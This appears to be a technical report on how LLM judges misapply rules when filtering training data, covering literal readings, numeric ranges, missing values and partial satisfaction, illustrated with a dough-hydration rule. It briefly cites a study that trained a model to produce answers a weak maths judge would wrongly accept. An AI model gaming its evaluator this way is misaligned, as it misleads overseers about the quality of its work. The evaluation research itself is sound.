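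Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no detectable change in how literally most of them read rules. Claude Sonnet 5 became less literal, with the effect of wording falling from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort. In a small sample of written reasoning, the models mostly argued from the rule's text and seldom mentioned its purpose, even in cases that violated only the purpose. A judge's stated reasons can therefore suggest that it read a rule literally, but they don't prove that purpose had no influence on its verdict.

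These results show that models can take account of more than a rule's literal wording. But every story stated why its rule existed, so the results don't show how a model handles a rule whose purpose is unstated, as in the folding rule. To accept the 76% dough, the judge has to recall or infer that wet dough is awkward to knead, and then give that more weight than the number.

### Which reading models choose by default

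*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five judge models decide whether scenarios complied with 56 written principles for the behaviour of AI systems. The researchers looked at scenarios where a narrow reading based on a principle's text and a broad reading based on its purpose gave opposite verdicts, and checked which reading each model's verdict matched when the prompt named neither. Most models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but the models read some principles more narrowly than others and often disagreed with each other.

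The type of rule may explain some of this. A principle about avoiding harm is open-ended, so a judge is likely to consider its purpose, whereas "65 to 75%" appears to leave nothing to interpret.

Favoring a rule's purpose over its wording can also cause errors. In another RuVerBench case, a criterion required an agent to write its visible output in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English output because the user had written in English. Replying in the user's language is usually sensible, but here it broke an explicit rule.

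### Evidence that judges are too strict

Language models are often too strict in actual judging tasks. Peng and colleagues examined leading models' errors on RuVerBench and identified two main kinds. One was partial satisfaction, where the judge counts a rule as met when only some of its conditions are. The other was requirement expansion, where the judge adds to what the rule requires. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, where it often turned optional conditions, or conditions that nothing had triggered, into requirements. For example, suppose a rule tells an agent to ask permission before deleting a file. A judge making this error would fail an agent for never asking, even if the agent deleted nothing and so had not broken the rule.

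The models' strictness varied with the kind of item they judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive than GPT-5.4 on coding transcripts and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were permissive and often accepted near-matches, while Claude was strict about details of fact and format. A judge chosen for its leniency on one kind of item may therefore be strict on another. Instructing judges to be flexible is not a reliable fix either, since it raised some judges' accuracy and lowered others'.

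Peng and colleagues based these profiles on errors they examined by hand, and they do not report how many errors of each kind they found. Only one of the six errors they describe in detail is a false no. RuVerBench therefore shows that requirement expansion happens in strong models, but not that it is their most common mistake.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides counts from an audit of legal answers. The study used GPT-4o to judge answers to real questions about South Korean fire-safety law. For each question, GPT-4o received the National Fire Agency's official answer and decided whether a model's answer was correct and sufficiently comprehensive. Two of the researchers also rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

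| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge wrongly rejected twelve answers for every one it wrongly approved. Its precision was about 99% and its specificity about 97%, but its recall was only 85%. A training-data filter that kept only the answers this judge approved would produce a dataset that was almost entirely sound, but it would discard 15% of the good answers.

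Chae and colleagues suggest that the judge treated short official answers as complete, so it penalised answers that added detail. They also mention answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. The prompt told the judge to return a single character without giving reasons, so both explanations are inferred from its verdicts and are less certain than the count.

One of their examples is debatable. Someone asked whether open-air vehicle ramps contain places that need no fire detector. The official answer cited an exemption for places where air flows in from outside and advised checking with the local fire station. The model listed eight exemptions, including that one. The judge rejected the list, but the human raters accepted it. A strict reader could reasonably object that a general list doesn't tell the questioner which exemption covers the ramp. The judge may also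 have been strict partly because it was instructed to check for comprehensiveness.

### Literal readings of what people say

Tests of implied meaning offer less direct evidence. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) introduces a multiple-choice benchmark of 1,886 items in English and Mandarin Chinese. It covers irony, indirect requests, humour and other language whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning. For example, "The kitchen is a bit warm" may be a request to open a window. For six of the eight types of item, each wrong option is labelled with the kind of misreading it represents.

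Across eight models, literal readings were the most common type of error in 31 of the 32 breakdowns by model and language. On short, purpose-written items, literal readings made up 79% of errors in English and 66% in Chinese. People make literal errors too, so Cao and colleagues had ten native speakers of each language answer the items that were based on television dialogue. Literal readings formed a larger share of the models' errors than of the human errors in every comparison. The gap was widest for irony in Chinese (76% against 15%) and narrowest for English remarks that imply something by breaking a conversational norm (65% against 60%).

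These are shares of errors, which can be high even when errors are rare. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% on the short English items, so it made few errors. The comparison with people pools all eight models, and the weaker ones made most of the mistakes. Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, and they point out that a literal option often repeats words from the remark, which may make models more likely to choose it. Interpreting a remark is also a different task from applying a rule, although both can require working out what the author wanted beyond the literal words.

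Prompting changed the kind of error more reliably than it changed accuracy. Asking a model to consider what the speaker thought and intended lowered the share of literal readings, while asking it to reason step by step raised it slightly. But on the short items, many errors shifted from the literal reading to another wrong one. A developer who warns a judge against literalism should expect some of the same shift, where the judge rejects the 76% dough less often but might sometimes accept the 55% dough.

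Models may use a purpose when they are given one, but fall back on the wording when they have to infer it. This would fit most of the evidence. Nunes and colleagues supplied the purpose and found that models responded to it. The items in *PILAPS* left the speaker's intention unstated, and the models' errors were mainly literal readings. The studies used different tasks and models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A developer can test it easily by adding the purpose to a rule and having the model judge the same items again.

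### When people disagree about the right reading

A verdict can be called too literal only if the right reading of the rule is known, and qualified people sometimes disagree about it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 model judges with human examiners who marked essays from the Thai bar examination under one grading regulation. Two examiners gave one answer a 7 and a third gave it a 1. Another answer received 6, 6.5 and 2. The strict examiner read the regulation to mean that an answer without the decisive legal citation belongs near the bottom of the scale, even if its conclusion is correct.

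GPT-5.4 Nano scored the two answers 1 and 0.5, and its written justifications mentioned a missing citation. The model was adding a requirement by the two lenient examiners' marks, but was nearly right by the strict examiner's. According to the study, its reading was legitimate, but the model did not apply it consistently, and its scores over the whole set correlated with the strict examiner's at only 0.22. None of the other judges among the 26 leaned towards the strict examiner on the contested answers, so choosing a model can also mean choosing how the rule is read.

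Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this problem "ambiguity collapse" in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out or contest the meaning. They count a term as ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, or if it has one meaning with unclear boundaries, as "tall" does.

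The folding rule has both problems. "Kneaded" could mean only kneaded by hand, or it could include kneading by machine. A mixer can handle a 70% dough that would stick to a baker's hands, so bakers could disagree about whether the rule applies to a task that uses a mixer. Defining "kneaded" would settle this. The 75% limit has a fuzzy edge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that definitions help less with fuzzy edges, where someone still has to decide each borderline case.

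A yes/no verdict doesn't show how the judge chose to read the rule. The judge answers "no" to both the mixer task and the 55% dough, though the first answer depends on a disputed reading and the second on arithmetic. If the judge rejects every task that involves a mixer, it sets a policy for the dataset that the developer may never have considered.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often this happens. They also accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. This matters for filtering because a developer normally wants one consistent reading. Their objection is stronger when the rule concerns harm or political bias, because choosing a reading then means choosing values. They cite a test in which judge models disagreed on 85% of scenarios under a principle about benefit to humanity. Rewriting the principle until the models agreed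 would make the filter consistent, but someone would still have chosen whose idea of benefit it applies.

One remedy that is practical for a filter comes from a content-moderation pipeline, which judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to people if the verdicts differ. Differing verdicts mark the case as borderline and may show that the rule needs rewriting. The method misses ambiguities that the model always resolves the same way. For example, a judge that always takes "kneaded" to include kneading by machine will give the same answer under every paraphrase.

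### Telling a literal error from a badly written rule

When a judge's "no" looks wrong, either the judge or the rule may be at fault. The developer can start by comparing the judge's reason with the rule, one condition at a time. If the reason relies on a condition that appears in neither the rule nor the rest of the prompt, the judge has added a requirement. If the prompt required explicit evidence for a "yes" and there was none, the judge followed its instructions and the developer needs to change the prompt.

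If every condition in the judge's reason comes from the rule, the next step is to show the rule and the item, exactly as the judge saw them but without its verdict, to two or three people who know the subject. If they all answer yes, the judge has read the rule too literally. If they disagree with each other or all answer no, the rule fails to express what the developer meant, and a better judge would not solve the problem.

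*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists defects in such a rule. They include assumptions about the context that the task does not support and excessive constraints, such as false precision where several reasonable alternatives would do. The guide makes an exception for strictness that the task requires, such as exact field names in a data file. By this standard, the 75% limit in the folding rule is a defect if readers will take it as a sharp boundary.

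The developer can then add the purpose to the rule and run the same judge again. For the folding rule, the developer could add "Wet dough sticks to the hands and is awkward to knead." The test should include the 76% dough, the 55% dough and the 55% dough made with 70% rye flour. If only the 76% dough changes to yes, the judge could apply the purpose, but the original rule didn't state it. If the 76% dough stays at no, the judge is still applying the number literally, even though the rule now includes the reason for it. If the 55% doughs also change to yes, the added sentence has made the judge too lenient, and the developer needs a different wording or a different judge.

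## Misreading numbers, ranges and units

A judge may recognise why wet dough needs folding but still get a number wrong and reject a suitable recipe. Applying a numeric condition, such as the one in the folding rule, takes six steps, and the judge can make a mistake at any of them. It has to find the right quantity in the item, convert or calculate it, identify the range in the rule, determine whether the range includes its endpoints, compare the quantity with the range, and decide what to do if the quantity is missing.

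| Step | Item | Failure | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the quantity | A 55% dough made with 70% rye flour | Takes the share of rye for the share of water | Yes |
| Convert or calculate | 4 cups of flour and 1½ cups of water | Divides cups by cups and gets 37.5% | No |
| Identify the range | A crumpet batter with 110% water, too thin to fold | Keeps "at least 65%" and drops the upper end | Yes |
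| Settle whether the ends count | 500 g flour and 375 g water, exactly 75% | Treats 75% as outside the range | No |
| Compare | A 55% dough | Quotes both the 55% and the range correctly, then answers yes | Yes |
| Handle a missing value | A very sticky dough with no figures | Treats the missing figure as a failed condition | No |

Judging the recipe in cups by volume gives the wrong answer because bakers' percentages compare weights. A cup of water weighs about 237 g and a cup of flour only about 125 g, so the water in the dough weighs about 71% as much as the flour, and the correct answer is yes.

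A judge can also make a mistake and still reach the right verdict. If it divides the weight of the water by that of the whole dough instead of the flour, it calculates 35% for the 55% dough and correctly rejects it. The mistake changes the verdict only when it moves a dough across a limit, so a judge with faulty arithmetic can score well on a test set of mostly clear cases.

### How often judges fail on numbers

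Current judges' Numbers scores on RuVerBench suggest that they usually get numeric criteria right. But even the top score, 93.8%, means that about one verdict in sixteen is wrong if "yes" and "no" are equally common as correct answers.

A small judge model can miss a simple addition error. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, to judge whether the final answers to school maths problems were correct. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The judge accepted an answer that worked out all three numbers correctly but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. That answer is not typical, because it came from a model Wang was training to produce answers this judge would accept. But even before that training, the judge accepted 22% of wrong answers at a threshold where it accepted 80% of correct ones.

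Judges that do well on text may do worse on numbers. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma-2-27b to mark answers in most of its experiments, but used Gemini 1.5 Pro for a set of school maths problems because Gemini was noticeably better at evaluating numbers.

Much of the other evidence comes from medicine, where a judge decides whether a patient meets the entry criteria of a clinical trial. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of this work, sort the errors by where they arise:

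- in extracting information, the model misses or misreads a number, a unit, a time span or a negation;
- in reasoning, it fails to draw a conclusion that an expert would draw, contradicts what the prompt states, or decides too early when information is missing;
- in answering, it gives a verdict that contradicts its own explanation, as with the 55% dough in the table.

The survey does not count how often each error occurs. It does report that models recognise measurements well but still struggle with negation.

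### When the item gives a range too

Many items give a range instead of a single value. A task might ask for a dough with "60 to 70% water, depending on the flour". Whether the folding rule applies then depends on what "applies" means. If the rule's range runs from L to U and the item's range runs from a to b, then:

- every value in the item's range satisfies the rule if L ≤ a and b ≤ U;
- at least one value satisfies it if a ≤ U and b ≥ L;
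- the item covers the whole of the rule's range if a ≤ L and b ≥ U.

With L = 65 and U = 75, these tests give different answers.

| Water in the item | Every value fits | Some value fits | Covers the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 68 to 72% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 to 70% | No | Yes | No |
| 60 to 80% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 to 60% | No | No | No |

A rule gives the same result for a single value whether it is read as "every" or "some", so a developer who tests it only on single values won't notice that it is ambiguous. The filter keeps the 60 to 70% task under "some", although the advice helps only a baker who chooses the wetter end, and drops it under "every". Either reading is defensible, but the developer has to specify one in the rule. Otherwise, the reading is left to the judge and may vary from item to item. A filter that removes hazardous documents has more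 reason to use "some", because a document whose range only partly overlaps a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

Some judges' errors look as if the judge required a text to cover the whole range named in a criterion, which is seldom what a developer means. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers at selecting studies for five medical reviews. The models judged 10,819 studies from their titles and abstracts, then judged the more promising ones again from the full text. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected some studies of people over 40 or over 70 when the criterion was adults aged 18 and over. Everyone over 40 is also over 18, so these studies meet the criterion whether it 
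requires every participant to be in the range or only some. They fail only if a study has to cover all adults, or if the judge looks for matching numbers instead of comparing them.

This error cannot have been very common. Gemini missed 2 of the 181 eligible studies at the first stage and 8 to 12 at the second, depending on the run, and the age error was one of several causes. All three models also date from 2024 or early 2025. The case is still instructive for data filtering because the model got a trivial comparison wrong.

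When a criterion accepted "any of the following", Qwen 2.5 often required all of them. It missed 33 of the 181 eligible studies at the first stage, more than either of the other models, though the researchers also attribute its misses to gaps in clinical knowledge.

"Applies" could also mean that most of the item fits. Looareesuwan and colleagues found that Gemini failed to recognise that studies qualified when at least half of their patients met the criteria. A judge cannot determine this from the ends of a range, because a study of people aged 10 to 60 might consist mostly of adults or mostly of children. It needs the distribution of ages or an explicit count.

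Some items imply a range without stating it. A cup of flour weighs about 120 g to 140 g, depending on how tightly the baker packs it, so in the recipe with 4 cups of flour and 1½ cups of water, the water could weigh between 63% and 74% as much as the flour. The figure of 71% comes from assuming an average cup.

### Ranges that are only typical

Interval tests treat limits as exact, but many rules, including the folding rule, give only a typical range. For such a rule to work as a numeric test, the developer has to set limits wider than the range in the original advice.

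The two limits of a range need not widen equally. If a guideline recommends folding dough at 65 to 75% hydration, the reason for folding still holds above 75%, until the dough turns into batter, but it fades below 65%. A developer might therefore test for 65 to 85%, moving only the upper limit.

Items can be vague in the same way. "About 70% water" is safely inside the range, but "about 65%" might mean 63%, which is outside it. A developer who wants the judge to accept such borderline values has to say so in the rule.

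### People misread limits too

Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, compared five clinicians with an automated system on 30 invented cancer patients. Each case was two or three sentences long, with seven criteria to check, such as an age of 18 to 80 inclusive. The possible answers were eligible, not eligible and ambiguous, and the clinicians were instructed to mark a case ambiguous if a value was missing or not numeric.

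The clinicians made five errors in 150 verdicts. Two clinicians accepted the same 83-year-old, and one accepted a patient whose liver enzyme reading was 57 against a maximum of 40. The other two errors involved missing values. One clinician rejected a patient whose bilirubin result was missing, and another accepted a patient whose notes described physical fitness in words where the protocol required a score. All five clinicians were experienced in drug development, so a developer should not assume that human labels are correct on numeric items.

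TrialTriage made no errors on these cases, or on 60 others that only the system classified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the seven values from the text, but an ordinary program checked them against the limits, so this result does not show that a model judge would have compared 83 with 80 correctly.

The perfect score is also weak evidence about harder material. Zero errors in 30 cases could still mean a true error rate of up to about 12%, and zero in 90 a rate of up to 4%. The cases were short and tidy, and the models that wrote them used the same seven criteria as the program. Kern presents the result as a test of whether the system works as designed, not of how well it would perform on real records.

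### Extracting with a model and comparing with code

The main remedy for numeric errors is to divide the work as TrialTriage does, with the model extracting the values and a program doing the calculation. For the folding rule, the model would return the weights of the flour and water and the passage that states them, or mark a weight as missing. A program would then calculate the water percentage and answer "yes" if it is between 65 and 75 inclusive, "no" if it is outside that range, and "undecided" if either weight is missing. The program makes no division errors and treats 75% the same way in every item. It can also convert cups to grams using a table that the developer has checked.

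Asking for the two weights is safer than asking for "the percentage", because a model asked for a percentage may return the 70 in the rye recipe. The program cannot detect that mistake and would return yes.

Code also applies a rule more literally than any judge. A model might accept the 76% dough because it interprets the rule by its purpose, but the program will reject it every time unless the developer has widened the range. At least the decision about 76% is then visible in one line of code, instead of depending on how the judge reads each item.

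TrialTriage shows how badly a rigid program can fail when the wording varies. When Kern first ran the program on the 30 cases written by the model Grok 4, it disagreed with the answer key on more than half of them. The program accepted only "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", but some of the cases used "pancreatic cancer", which meant the same disease under the protocol. Kern added the second term before the final test. Such a failure is easy to spot and fix, but it affects every item with the unexpected wording, whereas a language model would probably have treated the terms as equivalent.

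### Turning the rule into code

A developer can type the limits for one folding rule by hand, but with hundreds of rules, a model also has to extract the limits from the rules. In *SATIR*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a search system that does this for clinical trials. It standardises units and stores each numeric condition as a lower and an upper limit, each marked as included or excluded. "Aged 18 to 80 inclusive" becomes a lower limit of 18 and an upper limit of 80, both included.

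Models proved unreliable at translating a whole trial at once. SATIR therefore has the model restate the criteria as separate, self-contained sentences, link the medical terms to a standard vocabulary, and write the formal conditions one at a time, with checks on each. It also turns exclusions into requirements, which can change whether a range includes its limit. "Exclude doughs above 75%" becomes "at most 75%", which keeps a dough at exactly 75%, while "exclude doughs of 75% or more" becomes "below 75%", which excludes it.

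VERDICT, a later system that builds on SATIR's representation, decides whether a patient is eligible for a trial. A model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numeric conditions can all be true at once, then derives the verdict. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which introduces VERDICT, includes an audit of the translations.

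The audit covered 348 criteria from 40 trials. These contained 1,092 single conditions, such as an age limit or a diagnosis, and the translation preserved the meaning of all but four. At the level of whole criteria, 328 (94.3%) were fully correct. The 20 failures were mostly about how conditions fit together:

| Failure | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Wrong nesting, or wrong "if" structure | 8 |
| Mishandled negation | 7 |
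| Omitted condition | 4 |
| Changed meaning of a condition | 1 |

The error that matters most for ranges is losing one end. The translation did this in at least 4 of the 40 trials, for instance by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". The audit reported these cases separately from those 20 because the remaining end was correct. For a filter, half a range can be worse than none because it looks like a working test. If the folding rule became "at least 65%", the program would approve every batter in the collection.

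The figures may also flatter the translations. Another language model carried out the audit, under a lenient standard that accepted reasonable paraphrases.

An error in translating a rule affects every item the program checks against that rule. In VERDICT, one mistranslated criterion could change the verdict for every patient paired with the trial it belongs to. But these errors take little work to find, because a person can review the translated rules instead of the verdicts. A developer with 200 rules and 10,000 tasks would have two million verdicts but only 200 translated rules to read.

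### Whether code improves the verdicts

On 363 human-labeled pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT had an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best system in which a language model decided eligibility directly. Another system that used a solver scored only 0.700, so handing the logic to a program is not enough by itself. Every system used GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, and a direct judge might close some of the gap with more reasoning.

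VERDICT still disagreed with the human labels on 59 of the 363 pairs. Information missing from the patient's record caused 31 of these disagreements, the largest group. Another 14 arose because the human labels measured relevance, which is broader than strict eligibility. Translation errors caused 10.

SATIR's weak point is translation instead. Zhou and colleagues examined 57 suitable trials that SATIR had clearly missed and a rival system had found. Parsing the patient's record caused 14 of the misses and parsing the trial caused 13, which together make up nearly half. SATIR translates each patient and each trial once, separately. VERDICT extracts the patient's details again for each trial, a design its developers chose for accuracy. For 200 rules and 10,000 tasks, separate translation takes 10,200 passes, while extraction for every pair takes two million.

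SATIR limits the damage by using the program only for a first pass. It drops any condition it can't translate safely, so that condition can't wrongly exclude a trial, and a language model then reads the original text of the remaining trials. In a data filter, a program could similarly discard tasks that clearly state an amount of water outside the range, and a judge could read the rest.

This would also raise the base rate. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 items were true matches and the judge had 90% recall and specificity. If the program removed 6,000 of the 9,500 non-matches without losing a match, the judge would wrongly keep 350 items instead of 950, and precision would rise from 32% to 56%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the items the program leaves behind are harder to judge.

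### Deciding what a missing value means

Arithmetic can't settle a case that gives no figures, such as one that describes a dough only as sticky. TrialTriage marks cases with missing facts as ambiguous and emails the doctor in charge. In a test with six ambiguous cases, where Kern played the doctor, four replies supplied the missing facts and the system classified those patients. A developer filtering millions of items has nobody to ask, so the filter needs a default for unclear cases.

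The default for missing or unclear information can change the results considerably. Looareesuwan and colleagues told their models to treat such information as meeting the criterion when judging abstracts, and as failing it when judging full texts. Gemini missed 2 eligible studies when judging abstracts and between 8 and 12 when judging full texts. Full texts are also much longer than abstracts, so the stricter default may explain only part of the increase.

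SATIR uses a subtler policy, which assumes that doctors would record anything important. A patient whose record mentions only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because a doctor might leave out "acute", but not a trial for ruptured appendicitis, because no doctor would leave out "ruptured". Under a similar policy for dough, the judge would consider whether the writer would have mentioned the missing fact. Someone asking why a dough sticks to the table may not think to state its water content, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the dough is wet. A full recipe that lists flour, salt and yeast but no water is more likely to be incomplete than dry.

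Writing a default for missing values into the prompt may not work. VERDICT's developers gave two direct systems an explicit policy for missing values and measured how often the systems' verdicts matched those the policy required. Agreement was between 63% and 70% without the policy, depending on the system and model, and between 65% and 68% with the policy in the prompt. Filling in each missing value according to the policy before the model gave its verdict raised agreement to between 71% and 81%. If a developer cares how the filter treats missing values, it is safer to have the model report that a value is missing and let a program apply the default.

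### Finding the step that fails

One way to test a judge on numbers is to change a value and see whether the verdict changes. VERDICT ran a general version of this test on patients whom a direct system had rejected, editing each record to remove the stated reasons for rejection and running the system again. The verdict changed to eligible in only 27% to 65% of the valid cases, depending on the system. The edits covered every kind of condition, and a clinician found about a fifth of the sampled edits faulty, so the result is better evidence of unreliable reasons than of misread numbers.

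A single numeric rule is simpler to test. The developer can write one plain baking task with 500 g of flour and change only the amount of water.

| Water | Percentage | Right answer | A wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 g | 55% | No | The judge ignores the range |
| 325 g | 65% | Yes | It excludes the lower end |
| 350 g | 70% | Yes | It fails to calculate, or divides by the wrong weight |
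| 375 g | 75% | Yes | It excludes the upper end |
| 380 g | 76% | Yes | It treats a typical range as exact |
| 550 g | 110% | No | It has dropped the upper end |

The pattern across the six verdicts is more informative than any single one. A judge that divides by the weight of the whole dough will answer no to all six, because even 550 g of water is only 52% of the total. If the verdicts switch between yes and no without a clear pattern, the judge's arithmetic is probably unreliable.

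The developer can then run the same six doughs with the percentages written out. If the judge is right about the percentages and wrong about the grams, the error is in the calculation, and doing that in code should help. If it makes the same mistakes in both versions, the problem is how it reads or applies the range, and the developer needs to restate the limits or do the comparison in code as well.

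## Saying yes to a rule that does not apply

A judge may wrongly say yes to a rule when a text meets only some of its conditions, an error called partial satisfaction. It may also say yes because the text is on the rule's topic, ignoring the conditions, or because it applies a similar rule instead or overlooks a negation or an exception.

These made-up reasons show how each error might look for the folding rule. The right answer in each example is no. In the wrong-rule example, the prompt also contains a rule about how long to knead stiff dough.

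| Error | Task | Judge's reason for saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | Modelling dough for children, with 500 g flour and 350 g water | The dough has 70% water, which is inside the range. |
| Topic match | A 55% dough | The task is about handling bread dough. |
| Wrong rule | A 55% dough | The rule explains how to knead a stiff dough. |
| Missed negation | "Last week's 70% dough was too wet, so today's has 55%" | The task mentions a dough with 70% water. |

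Most of these reasons are true but incomplete. The modelling dough does contain 70% water, but it isn't bread dough. In these errors, the judge's reason usually leaves out one of the rule's conditions, whereas in requirement expansion it adds one. A developer can look for these errors by listing the rule's conditions and checking which ones the reason mentions.

### Checking one condition and stopping

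Peng and colleagues illustrate partial satisfaction with a condensed case from RuVerBench. An agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule to the user. When the user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the agent had refused to reveal secrets, which was true but did not address the criterion.

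Partial satisfaction is probably more common on rules as people normally write them, since RuVerBench leaves out criteria with several independent conditions.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, describe a shortcut that would produce such errors. They call it salient-constraint checking: the model finds the most prominent condition, checks it, and decides on that basis alone. If c* is the most prominent condition, then:

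- a correct judge says yes only if every condition holds;
- a judge using the shortcut says yes if c* holds.

The shortcut is wrong only when c* holds and some other condition fails, and it then gives a false yes. A test can't detect this error if every item fails c*, the prominent condition. Liu and colleagues argue that existing tests of scientific fact-checking have this weakness, because test makers usually create a false claim by changing one obvious element, such as a number or a name.

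To expose the shortcut, the researchers created about 200 new false claims for each of three test sets, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. The evidence supported the prominent part of each new claim but contradicted a less prominent part, such as an overgeneralised conclusion. GPT-5-mini generated the claims, and people removed those that were ambiguous or accidentally true. The table gives the percentage of false claims that four of the models rejected, first for ordinary false claims and then for the new ones.

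| | Clinical trial reports | Scientific tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |

All eight commercial models in the comparison did worse on the new claims in all three sets. Stopping early may not fully explain this, because spotting the fault often required combining several facts. Accuracy did not improve consistently when the researchers gave the models the relevant facts one by one, but it improved when the researchers also explained how the facts fitted together. The models often had the facts they needed and failed to draw the conclusion, so an instruction to check every condition may not be enough. The folding rule's conditions are easier to check because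 a judge can consider the kind of dough and the amount of water separately.

The models' written reasoning still helped distinguish correct rejections from wrong acceptances. Liu and colleagues had a language model score, from 0 to 100, how thoroughly the models checked the parts of each claim in their reasoning. On the new claims about clinical trials, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91 when it correctly rejected a claim and 65 when it wrongly accepted one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed similar gaps.

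A developer can build the same kind of test with cases that each break one of the rule's conditions. If a judge rejects the 55% bread dough but accepts the modelling dough, it is probably checking only the water content.

### Matching words instead of conditions

In search, a passage can share a query's vocabulary without answering it. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu and colleagues measured how easily shared words mislead their four small judges. They took passages that both the human assessors and the model had found irrelevant, added one sentence at the start, and had the model grade them again from 0 to 3. For the query "do goldfish grow", the added sentence was one of these:

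- the query itself;
- a statement that the words "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping;
- a genuine answer that used neither word.

Gemma-3-4B gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade when the query was pasted into them, though Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were more robust. The meaningless sentence about word grouping raised Gemma's grades about as much as a genuine answer did, while Qwen mostly still graded passages with that sentence 0. Most models gave passages with a genuine answer only a 1 or a 2. That may be fair when only one sentence is relevant, but it makes the top grades for the pasted query even harder to justify.

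On yes/no questions, every model assigned an average probability above 95% to its verdicts, whether they were right or wrong. Discarding low-confidence yes verdicts would therefore have removed few of the wrong ones.

Keyword matching is a particular risk when a model writes the tasks from the rules, because those tasks tend to repeat a rule's vocabulary whether or not they meet its conditions. For example, a task written from the folding rule will probably mention water, folding and kneading even if the dough has 55% water.

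### Applying the wrong rule

Asking the judge about one rule at a time mostly keeps it from confusing one rule with another. But asking about every pair of rule and task is expensive, so a developer may be tempted to put many rules in one prompt and ask which apply. The judge then has to find the right rule as well as apply it.

*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on this combined task. The judge receives a company's guidelines and a customer-service dialogue. For each of the agent's replies, it must identify the guideline that governs the reply and determine whether the reply violates it. The 318 dialogues cover an airline (85), healthcare (111) and insurance (122), and average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

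The labels come from the way the researchers generated the dialogues:

1. They collected guidelines from real companies, anonymised them, and had a model add more.
2. A model wrote altered guidelines that were incompatible with the originals.
3. For each dialogue, the researchers replaced 30% of the steps in a workflow with altered versions. Half the time, they also replaced a guideline that applies only under a certain condition.
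4. One model played the agent and followed the altered document. Another played the customer and steered the conversation towards the altered guidelines.
5. A third model selected the guideline for each reply. If it was an altered one, the reply counted as a violation.

The judge under test sees only the original guidelines. Yang and colleagues made the violations hard to spot by keeping an altered guideline only if one model confirmed that it changed the agent's behaviour and another model failed to notice a violation. Miss rates are therefore probably higher on this benchmark than on ordinary violations.

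This selection could also have included some replies that were not violations, since a model that finds nothing wrong is sometimes right. A human expert who checked 100 airline cases disagreed with the violation-spotting model on 16 of them, and with the model that checked for changed behaviour on only 3. In another 100 cases, the expert disagreed 5 times with the model that checked whether replies followed their assigned guidelines.

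GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored as follows, in percent.

| | Compliant replies | Violating replies | Whole dialogue correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 92.9 | 77.7 | 28.4 |
| Insurance | 91.9 | 83.9 | 30.0 |
| Airline | 91.7 | 81.1 | 47.3 |

To be marked correct on a compliant reply, the judge had to name the right guideline and find no violation. On a violating reply, it only had to report a violation. If yes means "this reply complies", GPT-5 gave a false yes on 16% to 22% of the violating replies.

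The researchers then classified GPT-5's errors by hand.

| Cause | Compliant replies | Violating replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong guideline | 119 | 180 |
| Read the guideline too strictly | 25 | 0 |
| Reasoned faultily from step to step | 25 | 1 |
| Ignored key evidence | 19 | 33 |
| Accepted behaviour that was not equivalent | 0 | 41 |
| Misunderstood the text | 12 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 0 |
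| **Total** | **208** | **256** |

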